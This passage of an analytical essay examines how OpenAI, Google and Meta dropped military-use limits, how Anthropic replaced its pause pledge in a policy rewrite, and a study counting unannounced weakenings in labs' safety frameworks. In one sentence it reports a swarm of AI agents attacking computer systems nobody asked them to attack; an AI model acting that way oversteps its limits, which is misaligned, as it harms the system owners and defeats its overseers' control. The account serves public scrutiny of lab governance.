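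Google's change fits its stated reasons less well. The old list let Google sell general-purpose models to the Pentagon for most tasks, because its weapons clause excluded only technologies whose main purpose or implementation was to injure people. Google might justify dropping that clause by arguing that democracies also need AI in weapons, but this wouldn't explain why it dropped the promise on surveillance too. That promise covered only surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and Hassabis and Manyika never explained why leading in AI required the freedom to assist with it.

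Of the three companies' changes, Meta's exception fits its purpose best. If Chinese military researchers were using Llama while American contractors obeyed the licence, the ban on military use restrained only the people who respected it. Meta fixed that imbalance by exempting the United States and four allies, and kept the ban for everyone else. The exemption did nothing to stop the Chinese researchers, but keeping the ban unchanged wouldn't have stopped them either.

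### What each lab gained, and who else had moved

The other four checks give a similar picture.

| Check | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance | No known objection to outside pressure | None known; it fired staff who protested against a military contract | None known |
| Comparison | Google kept its promise on weapons for another year | OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were already working with defence agencies | Anthropic opened Claude to defence agencies the same month |
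| Gain | Anduril partnership and a Pentagon pilot | Pentagon agreement and a place on GenAI.mil | Political support for open models |
| Reversal | Later rules allow more military work | Has not restored the list | Ban still in the text, exemption still in place |

If nobody threatened OpenAI, Google and Meta, their lack of resistance means little, because they had nothing to resist. But because they didn't resist, they lack the kind of evidence that makes Anthropic's account of its own dispute so convincing.

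Google did face competitive pressure. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reported that Anthropic agreed in November 2024 to supply Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir and Amazon. By February 2025, therefore, Google's main American rivals were all pursuing this market, and Google may have worried about falling behind. However, Google had kept its promise on weapons for more than six years, and with its advertising income it could have kept it longer without endangering the company.

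OpenAI can't make the same argument about its January 2024 change, because it was the first of the three to relax its limits on military use. If anything, its decision added to the pressure on Google.

Meta's gain was mostly political, since it doesn't sell Llama the way OpenAI sells access to its models. People in Washington were debating whether companies should release such powerful models at all, and the Reuters story had just given opponents a vivid example. A government that relies on open models has a reason not to restrict them. Fortune (2024) described Clegg's announcement as perhaps above all an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the right one. It also noted that Meta was an investor in Scale AI, one of the contractors.

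None of these gains proves a selfish motive, but where there is no known threat, they are a more natural explanation than compulsion.

### The case for the labs

Democratic countries need armies, and a company that sells software to banks ought to have a reason for refusing to sell it to the military. Much military work is also harmless or plainly good, such as repairing aircraft, treating veterans and protecting hospitals from hackers.

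In its July 2026 principles, OpenAI argued that accountable institutions, rather than a small group of private actors, should decide how governments use AI. It warned that if authoritarian states have powerful AI and democracies lack it, the balance of power could shift against human rights and the rule of law. It added that by working with governments, a lab can also help courts, legislators and auditors understand the technology well enough to oversee it.

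This is close to the Pentagon's argument against Anthropic and has the same weakness. OpenAI still refuses to support some uses, so it evidently accepts that a company may turn down an elected government. So the disagreement is about which limits a company should keep, and the democratic argument alone can't settle that.

The labs can also fairly say that some of the old rules were poor. OpenAI listed "military and warfare" as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm, which left unclear whether the ban covered only dangerous military uses or also stopped an army clinic from using ChatGPT to write its staff rota. The Intercept found signs that American military personnel were already using customised versions of ChatGPT for paperwork, and OpenAI had declined the year before to say whether it would enforce the ban. If a company doesn't enforce a rule, repealing it removes little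 protection. Google's promise about weapons was much clearer, so this defence helps Google less.

### The critics' case

Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer who had flagged the risk of military use in a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers, thought that the 2024 edit replaced a concern for safety with a concern for legality. She pointed out that plenty of warfare is lawful, and that a language model that invents facts could make military operations less precise and kill more civilians. Models are far more reliable now than in January 2024, so her objection has less force against routine uses, but it still matters for the most dangerous ones. Amodei relied on a similar argument two years after the edit, when he refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare.

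Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, objected to OpenAI limiting its ban to weapons. Such a ban still lets a lab support the planning and command systems around weapons, and she thought it would be disingenuous for a company to do that while denying involvement in weapons. OpenAI's 2026 principles openly discuss targeting and the use of force, which brings the company closer to her description of the facts, though not to her conclusion.

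Google's critics focused on its broken promise. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that Google had replaced definite commitments with vague ones just as the government was relaxing its own rules. Amnesty International, which has documented how governments use AI for mass surveillance, said in *Google’s Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI* (2025) that Google had set a dangerous precedent. The complaint against Meta was different. Assaad (2024) argued in *Meta now allows military agencies to access its AI software* that the exception for military agencies created a moral dilemma for everyone who uses Llama, including people who had nothing to do with defence.

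Even someone who thinks the new rules are better might agree with the critics about how the labs introduced them. Employees and customers may have chosen a company partly because of its limits. Lazzaro remarked that the OpenAI of late 2024 was very different from the company its departing staff had joined. OpenAI and Google left journalists to find the deletions, when they could have announced them, explained why the old limits were wrong and let people respond.

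### Forced, persuaded or merely clarified

A lab that drops a rule may say that it still believes in the rule but could not keep it, or that it no longer believes in it. The first claim needs evidence of pressure strong enough to explain the change, while the second needs a reason why the rule was wrong or had become wrong.

At first, OpenAI didn't say that it had been forced to drop its limits or that it had changed its mind. In January 2024 it mostly presented the edit to its policy as a clarification, though its spokesperson and Makanju both admitted that it wanted to do work the old wording seemed to forbid. By July 2026 it was describing an "evolution in our approach", which it attributed to changes in AI's capabilities, its safeguards and the threats that countries face. OpenAI was now saying that its judgement had changed, and it supported that claim with several pages of argument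 that outsiders can examine. This explanation is much better than the first, but it doesn't show what the company was thinking in 2024.

Meta also presented its decision as its own judgement rather than something it had to do. Clegg argued that helping American and allied forces was good for security and for open-source AI.

Of the three companies, Google came closest to using outside pressure as an excuse. Hassabis and Manyika cited global competition but did not claim that it had left Google without a choice, so formally Google, too, had changed its judgement. But the appeal to competition was probably at least partly cover, because they never explained what was wrong with the old promises on weapons and surveillance, and the competition they described can't account for everything Google deleted.

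Google's managers may also never have been keen on the limits. They made the promises in 2018 after thousands of employees had protested and dozens had resigned. This was strong pressure but not coercion, because employees are entitled to leave. By 2025 the pressure was weaker, partly because Google had shown that it would fire protesters. Pichai may have believed in the principles when he announced them, and the market for military AI had grown since then. But if we apply the reversal check to the original promise, Google looks much like a company that had accepted its limits reluctantly and dropped them when it could.

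## Did competition force Anthropic to give up its pledge to pause?

Google mentioned global competition when it dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance, but it never explained why competition required this. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment a year later, on 24 February 2026, when it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) with version 3.0. It gave a much fuller argument than Google had, saying that a lab that paused alone could make the world less safe. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also answered critics at length, so outsiders can examine the reasons in unusual detail.

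### The pledge and its escape clause

In the first RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying releases "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the safety procedures for a model's level of danger. Scaling means training larger and more capable models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes this commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) and argues that many people relied on it.

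An ordinary commercial rival could not have triggered the "extreme emergency" exception in that version. Anthropic's example of such an emergency was a bad actor so reckless that it would probably cause an imminent global catastrophe, which AI could help stop.

The broader competitor clause of October 2024 did cover ordinary rivals, but only if their actions posed a serious risk to the world and the extra risk from Anthropic would therefore be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

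This clause still applied only if a rival moved first. If Anthropic had reached a new biological weapons threshold while everyone else was well short of it, the company would have had to stop until its safeguards were ready, whereas under version 3.0 it could continue.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had suggested a stricter escape clause in 2023, when Karnofsky was helping it develop the idea of such policies. A lab would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing the danger. It could then keep racing, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

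### What Anthropic replaced

The main differences between the old policy and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) are as follows.

| Subject | Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Stop training or delay release, unless the escape clause applies | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Theft of model weights by hostile states | Anthropic must protect against it at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the whole industry; Anthropic keeps its existing ASL-3 protections |
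| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, the lower being a model that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | One threshold, a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| Safeguards for future models | Tiers for two levels beyond current abilities | The next level only |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some unreleased models too |
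| Goals | Broad standards, mostly undefined at the higher levels | A public Roadmap of specific but non-binding goals |

Anthropic removed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, along with its promise to produce an "affirmative case" at that threshold explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. At the remaining threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument for safety, but promises only to pursue its own Roadmap goals and report on them.

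Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, its term for one that has reached the new AI research threshold. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

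Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it is clearly ahead. It will also try to match any competitor's better protection that costs about the same, but it does not have to delay anything to do so.

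These provisions will seldom bind, because a lab can rarely get clear evidence about models its rivals have not released. Karnofsky made the same point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and expected the provisions to do little good or harm. He had more confidence in the Risk Reports. If Anthropic thinks the industry is imposing a high level of risk and justifies continuing partly by pointing to rivals, it must publish its comparison with them and describe what it did to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

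A written admission of this kind would embarrass Anthropic and could help regulators. But Anthropic assesses its own risk and decides what to leave out of the public report. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk.

### Four more versions by July

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months, according to the log in version 3.4. In April it added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that the competitor provisions don't cover, but it did not restore its promise to pause. Later that month it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

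In May Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold covered models that could significantly help a capable team cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. The new one is harder to reach in one way, because the model must be able to stand in for scarce world-class experts, and easier in another, because damage on the scale of COVID-19 is enough.

The AI research threshold proved especially hard to define. In the July version, a model reaches it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also reached if AI progress roughly doubles in speed, probably because AI is doing the research. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

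Anthropic also explained that AI could be speeding up research dramatically without meeting this second test, if other factors were slowing progress by as much. It reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating. The test is a sensible way to look for runaway progress, but it would not detect a lab's growing dependence on AI researchers. In July, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information, Anthropic also replaced its practice of sharing fully unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff with a promise to share them with at least 200 employees.

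### Why Anthropic said it had to change

Anthropic's central argument was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. He denied that the company was making a U-turn.

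Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. Federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety. Some of the safeguards for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND had concluded that its highest standard for protecting model weights was not currently achievable, and would probably require help from national security agencies.

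Karnofsky said Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to make the weights safe from state-backed thieves by then without pausing, possibly for years, or giving security so much priority that the effect would be similar. If Anthropic stopped without convincing evidence of danger, he expected people to think it deluded and its rivals to raise money and recruit more easily.

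Karnofsky's most interesting argument doesn't depend on rivals. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt an "enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he didn't want it to work under that pressure.

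The temptation was real, and any lab that judges its own compliance with an expensive promise would face it. But Anthropic could have dealt with it by letting someone else judge. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) announced a step in that direction in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. If outsiders can check a lab's safety practices from the inside, a pause commitment is less likely to bias the lab's tests.

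Karnofsky and the company also disagreed about the main reason for the change. In the policy, Anthropic attributed it to a collective action problem. Karnofsky wrote that the rewrite was "first and foremost" about fixing design flaws, and that he had known for some time that strong regulation was unlikely. He also did not think the race was a prisoner's dilemma, in which two labs each drop a safeguard although both would rather keep it. He believed that some companies not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If so, a law could restrain them, but a voluntary agreement would not.

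This difference makes it harder to say that competition alone forced the change. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic would have had reasons to rewrite much of the policy even if its rivals had been more cautious. Both explanations could still be sincere, since a large organisation can make one decision for several reasons.

### Was it ever a promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the RSP, and it followed the proper procedure. Critics objected that its staff had described the policy as much firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. According to Mowshowitz, Habryka also remembered employees saying that Anthropic was ready to pause if it could not protect itself from state-backed hackers.

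In the best-known example, someone complained that the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had only been describing what the conditions were and had never denied that Anthropic might change them. Habryka thought this missed the point, because someone who can change a commitment at any time hasn't committed to much.

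Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, conceded more. He thought much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and said he was partly at fault. He also accepted that the RSP had played some part in recruiting people who worried about safety.

Karnofsky held Anthropic responsible for giving the impression that it had bound itself, but he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom. His own earlier writing had discussed escape clauses and presented the policies mainly as a route to regulation. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky's private comments to him had been consistent, and said his complaint was about other employees.

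The critics have the stronger argument. A right to revise a policy normally suggests that a company will correct details as it learns, and the pause was what gave the rest of the policy its force. Even so, Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz did not want the company to pause merely because it had once said it would. Both thought it should still answer for breaking its word, and a lab that is justified in dropping a promise can still owe something to the people who relied on it.

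### Could Anthropic have changed less?

The simplest alternative was to keep the pledge and use the escape clause if a reckless rival made it necessary. Williams and Freund considered this but preferred the rewrite because they feared the clause would tempt Anthropic to argue that its own models added little risk, even when they added a lot. But the new policy has a similar weakness, since Anthropic can still justify continuing by comparing itself with rivals. Anthropic now has to publish the comparison and get the board's approval, but it could have added both requirements to the old clause.

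Karnofsky said it would not obviously have been wrong for Anthropic to draft the new rules and hold them back until it needed the clause. His main objection was that employees would have had two incompatible plans, one listing whatever would make the risk low and the other what the company could realistically achieve. He also thought that dropping the promise at the last moment would send a worse signal to other labs than a principled revision.

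The signal is a serious consideration. Mowshowitz, despite his complaints, agreed that abandoning the pledge early was more honest than breaking it on the eve of a release. But honesty required Anthropic only to admit that it might not pause, not to remove the lower AI research threshold or the written safety case that went with it. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the Risk Reports conflicted less with the old policy than the Roadmap did, although he would not have wanted to write them under the old pressures.

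Williams and Freund suggested several modest promises that Anthropic could have made without losing the race, whatever its rivals did. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required its board to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability.

The Roadmap has had at least one success. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met the goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 deadline, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). This supports Karnofsky's view that achievable goals can motivate a company without the threat of a pause. But Anthropic was already moderately confident of reaching this goal when it set it, so the success is weak evidence of what it would do if a goal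 required it to stop.

### The ultimatum on the same day

Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day of Hegseth's ultimatum over military uses of Claude. The timing made it natural to suspect that Anthropic had dropped the pledge to placate the Pentagon, and Enterprise AI World cited the Pentagon's threats in its headline.

The Pentagon's ultimatum is unlikely to have caused the change, because work on it began much earlier. Karnofsky started pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum and months before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all restrictions. Thomas recalled that staff could see early discussion of something similar in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final version had been widely visible inside the company for at least three months. The Roadmap goal on safeguards is dated 19 February 2026, five days before Hegseth and Amodei met.

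The change also would not have given Hegseth what he wanted, because the pause commitment concerned whether Anthropic could train or release a model, not how the military could use it. If Anthropic had been trying to appease the Pentagon, it would hardly have dropped a commitment the Pentagon had not asked it to drop while keeping the two limits the Pentagon wanted removed.

The dispute might still have affected the publication date. Mowshowitz learned that the board had approved the changes only "very recently", and by then the dispute had been going on for weeks. But the rewrite took a year, so a threat that moved the announcement by a few days at most can't explain it.

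### How much did competition require?

No rival threatened Anthropic or demanded that it drop the pledge, and Karnofsky declined to name the companies he thought would exploit a pause. So Anthropic was responding to competitive pressure it expected, not to coercion. As late as July, it acknowledged that the situation it feared had not arisen. It had also put its ASL-3 safeguards in place alone, at what it called reasonable cost.

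A forecast can be a good reason to act before the predicted event happens. But forecasts about rivals also give a lab a convenient excuse, like the risks that Exley's students exaggerated. It therefore matters whether Anthropic also assumes the worst when doing so is against its interests. It did in May 2025, when it activated safeguards against biological weapons although it was unsure whether its model needed them. This makes it more believable that Anthropic sincerely feared less careful rivals.

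Competition explains some of the changes much better than others. It could explain why Anthropic dropped its open-ended promise to stop, and perhaps its promise to defend against hostile states, which might have slowed the company for years. It hardly explains why Anthropic dropped its promise to write a safety case at the lower AI research threshold, because writing one would not have stopped the company from keeping up with its competitors.

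There is little sign that Anthropic fought to keep the pledge. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising TIME's report, says that Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. If Anthropic had used the escape clause instead, it would have had to admit that AI was posing a serious risk and campaign for government action. Williams and Freund agreed that the collective action problem was real, but thought that Anthropic's lobbying for regulation fell short of what its own argument required. A company that needs a law to make its promise practical to keep should presumably lobby for that law as hard as it can.

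Some other labs also had competitor clauses, but before February 2026 no company is known to have stopped training for long because its framework required it. Nobody could therefore observe whether a lab would survive such a pause.

Anthropic gained the freedom to keep training. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that by September it was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, after two profitable quarters in a row. Investors would probably have worried about a promise that might halt the company's main product for years. Karnofsky also has a personal interest. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He made the disclosure long before the rewrite. His interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to have someone else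 check it.

Under the "but for" test, competition caused the change if Anthropic would have kept the pledge without it. Karnofsky wrote that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry would do the same, and under the new policy Anthropic promises to delay in roughly that case. So competition was probably a real cause of the decision to drop the pledge, not merely cover for it. But Anthropic was far from forced. It already had an exception for the danger it feared, that danger had not arrived, and it chose to act early because it disliked the old policy for other reasons too.

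### Can a lab stop alone?

The claim that "no lab can stop alone" could mean that stopping would ruin a lab, or that stopping would do no good. Kaplan and Karnofsky mainly argued the second. Anthropic has since held back twice, which gives some evidence on both claims.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations that could use it to secure their software. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, though its advantage at finding them was less clear. In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

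Mythos came up that October when Amodei and Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, argued about Anthropic's record. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei said that the company had held Mythos back for four months, presumably including some time before the April announcement, and had turned away firms under Chinese control. In November he claimed more broadly that Anthropic had often given up revenue, or substantial parts of its lead, for its mission.

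These decisions probably cost Anthropic money, so they are stronger evidence than a statement of values. But Amodei chose which decisions to mention, and examples of a company behaving well can't show how it behaved at other times. A lab about seven months ahead can also wait four months and still be in front. Mythos therefore shows that a leader can restrict a release and stay ahead, which is much easier than stopping training in a close race.

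The second case came closer to a real pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had delayed training of its next-generation model by at least six weeks. Eadicicco described a pause in releases, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) also reported a delay in training. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well it follows people's intentions and values. It was also moving more than 100 employees from model-building teams to safety and security work. No rival had agreed to stop at the same time.

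Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. If investors had thought that even a short solo delay would ruin the company, the price should have fallen. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, especially because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Six weeks is also much shorter than the years that Karnofsky feared the old policy might require.

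It is too early to know whether the delay did any good. Karnofsky had predicted that a pause would encourage other developers, while Karpf noted that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably in September when Amodei proposed slowing down, though this required no sacrifice from them. Karnofsky's pessimism will look justified if their companies use the six weeks to catch up. But if they also slow down, Anthropic will have given up its promise just before it could have worked.

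Amodei's view of pausing had changed by then. In September he wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much from the models of the time about the dangers of later ones. He thought they could learn more from current models, and that an extra year or two might greatly reduce the risk. He had also become worried because AI was speeding up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A pause had therefore become more useful in the months after Anthropic dropped its pledge.

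The November delay had other possible motives. Days before Anthropic's shares began trading that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared the company was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the first day of trading. Amodei called the delay proactive and said no safety or security incident had caused it. Outsiders should treat that explanation as carefully as the one for dropping the pledge, since a company can also be pushed into caution and present it as its own idea.

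Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A six-week pause with a rising share price probably doesn't meet that condition. But Anthropic has said it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and an extension while rivals release better models would be much harder to explain as good publicity.

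## How do labs weaken commitments without saying so?

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in a February 2026 rewrite, and its account of that rewrite ran to about 14,000 words. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts 86 material changes in the new version, 27 of which Anthropic's account does not mention at all.

A lab can weaken a commitment through a silent revision, a material change that the lab's own account of the revision does not identify. It can also leave the text alone but read it narrowly or not apply it. Either way, outsiders have to discover the change before they can ask what caused it.

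### Comparing the versions

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of the safety frameworks that twelve labs published after the Seoul summit. The collection has 43 files, including some that labs replaced without changing the version number. Zhu also gathered what each lab had published about each revision, such as changelogs, blog posts and redlines (copies with every change marked).

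Seven labs had published more than one version: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Naver, a South Korean internet company. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, including those that appeared only in the newer version. Zhu counted any statement that the lab will follow some practice as a commitment, whether its wording was as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

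For each commitment, Zhu recorded whether the lab had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or added it, or moved it to another document. A change was material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firmly it bound the lab, what the lab would disclose, or what would happen as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" was material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force was not. If a change strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, Zhu counted it as a weakening.

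Zhu then asked what someone would learn from reading only the lab's account. If the reader would know that this commitment had changed in this direction, the change was announced. If the account named the commitment, or the group it belonged to, without explaining how it had changed, the change was partly announced. Otherwise it was silent. The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient form:

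strict rate = (silent changes + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

Suppose Halden, the imaginary lab, makes ten material changes to its framework. Its changelog clearly describes four, covers three more with the line "We have updated our security section" without describing them, and omits the last three. The strict rate counts both the vaguely covered and the omitted changes, which gives 60%. The lenient rate counts only the omitted ones, which gives 30%. The difference is the share of changes that Halden partly announced.

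Zhu measured the direction of change separately and left out new commitments because they have no earlier version to compare with. If two of Halden's ten changes are new commitments and six of the other eight weaken old ones, the weakening share is 6 / 8, or 75%, although only 60% of all the changes weakened the framework.

### What the labs left out

The labs gave some account of the changes in eight of the twelve pairs. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and another 134 were only partly announced. The rate was 30% counting only the silent changes (the lenient rate) and 64% when the partly announced ones are included (the strict rate).

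The other four pairs were all from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu left them out of the rates, which makes the industry look better. If we count xAI's 88 material changes as silent, the strict rate rises to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI dropped a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models so that outsiders could test them more deeply. It kept only a clause about outside evaluation that it could apply at its discretion. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes that did not include this one.

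Anthropic silently weakened its best-known promise in October 2024, long before dropping it, by allowing interim measures when the full safeguards weren't ready. Meta went further in March 2025 and replaced its framework with an altered file under the same version number. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable ones available, but Meta deleted "match or", so the new file covered only models that would exceed them.

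The old version of Microsoft's framework promised a review discussion every six months, and the new version promised one at least every twelve. Microsoft announced the change as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that reviews would be less frequent. That explanation doesn't fit the change well, because the European Union's code of practice for AI developers requires a review at least once a year, and a company that holds two a year already complies.

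Labs that wrote more didn't give much more complete accounts. The strict omission rate was 70% when labs described their revisions in prose and 61% when they listed the changes, but with only eight pairs, that difference could easily be chance. Labs that listed more separate changes did tend to leave fewer out. Microsoft listed six items for 21 material changes and had the highest strict omission rate, 86%. Google DeepMind's latest revision had the lowest, 48%.

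### Were most of the changes for the worse?

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments across all twelve pairs. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The labs also added 173 commitments, so this doesn't mean that the frameworks became much weaker overall. With the additions included, those 230 changes make up about 48% of the total. Some additions were substantial, such as Anthropic's regular reports on risk, while others may bind a lab to very little.

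Labs were also less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. Under the strict standard, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the lenient standard, the gap almost disappears, with 33% and 30% silent. So labs were about as likely to mention a weakening in some form as a strengthening, but they were vaguer about the weakenings.

Zhu considers two explanations from sociology. Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, argued that in an organisation full of specialists nobody sees all the small departures from the rules together. At an AI lab, the people who write the changelog may remember the broad themes of a revision but overlook individual promises that changed. This would explain why accounts of revisions are incomplete, but not why labs describe weakenings less clearly than other changes.

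The other explanation is that organisations show outsiders an orderly set of rules that differs from what they do, so they publicise the rules they add more than those they loosen. Zhu thinks this fits the gap between weakenings and strengthenings better, but doesn't infer that anyone meant to mislead. The people who write the changelogs may just be proud of the new commitments.

The reason may be even more mundane. A new or stronger promise is usually a single thing with a name, so it is easy to list. A lab that loosens twenty detailed requirements will naturally summarise them in a phrase like "less prescriptive". The evidence for selective display is therefore modest. It also rests on only 54 strengthenings, and four of the eight pairs had four or fewer.

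### How far to trust the coding

Zhu used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to help with the first round of coding and then checked many of its decisions. No other person coded the changes independently. The later checks also used Claude models, so they can show that the instructions produce consistent answers, but not that people would agree with those answers. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result and settled the disagreements. Human coders would also be useful because Claude was judging documents by Anthropic and its competitors, although nothing suggests that it favoured Anthropic.

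The models agreed well on whether a change was material, but less well on whether a lab had announced it. On the second question, two more Claude models scored about 0.6 against Zhu's final codes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were over whether a lab had announced a change fully or only partly.

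The strict rate barely depends on how these disputes are settled, since it was 67% in an earlier round of coding. The lenient rate is much less stable. It was 53% until Zhu reread 249 disputed entries and decided that many of the silent changes had been partly announced. Both rates also depend on how finely the documents are divided. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

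It is also hard to know whether 64% is unusually high, because nobody has measured how completely banks or airlines describe changes to their own safety policies. The study shows that outsiders can't rely on a lab's summary of its own revision, but it is much weaker evidence that AI labs are more secretive than other companies.

### Unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind

Stelling and colleagues found similar weakening in two revisions they read closely while scoring the labs' frameworks. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It had also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but changed this to "we may notify". xAI published no explanation for these changes.

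Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025. Under the old version, the company would update its safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe enough, through further testing and new analysis of threats. Under the new version, it "may" update them if it considers this necessary. The revision also replaced the names of three internal councils that oversaw the company's decisions with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

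One of Google DeepMind's old thresholds concerned AI that speeds up AI research. A model would reach it if progress accelerated substantially from the rates of 2020 to 2024, for example to twice those rates. The new version refers only to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", so it is harder for an outsider to tell when a model has reached the threshold.

Unlike xAI, Google DeepMind published a post about its revision, in which it described its threshold definitions as "sharpened". Zhu judged that the post clearly announced three of the seven strengthenings in that version but none of the 17 weakenings.

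Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a lab may simplify its public document while improving what it does internally. Google DeepMind might also have had a good reason to drop the doubling example (perhaps nobody could measure it), but it could have given that reason in a sentence.

### Weaker promises to pause

Labs made some of their most important weakenings openly. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some had made their pledges depend on what competitors did. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

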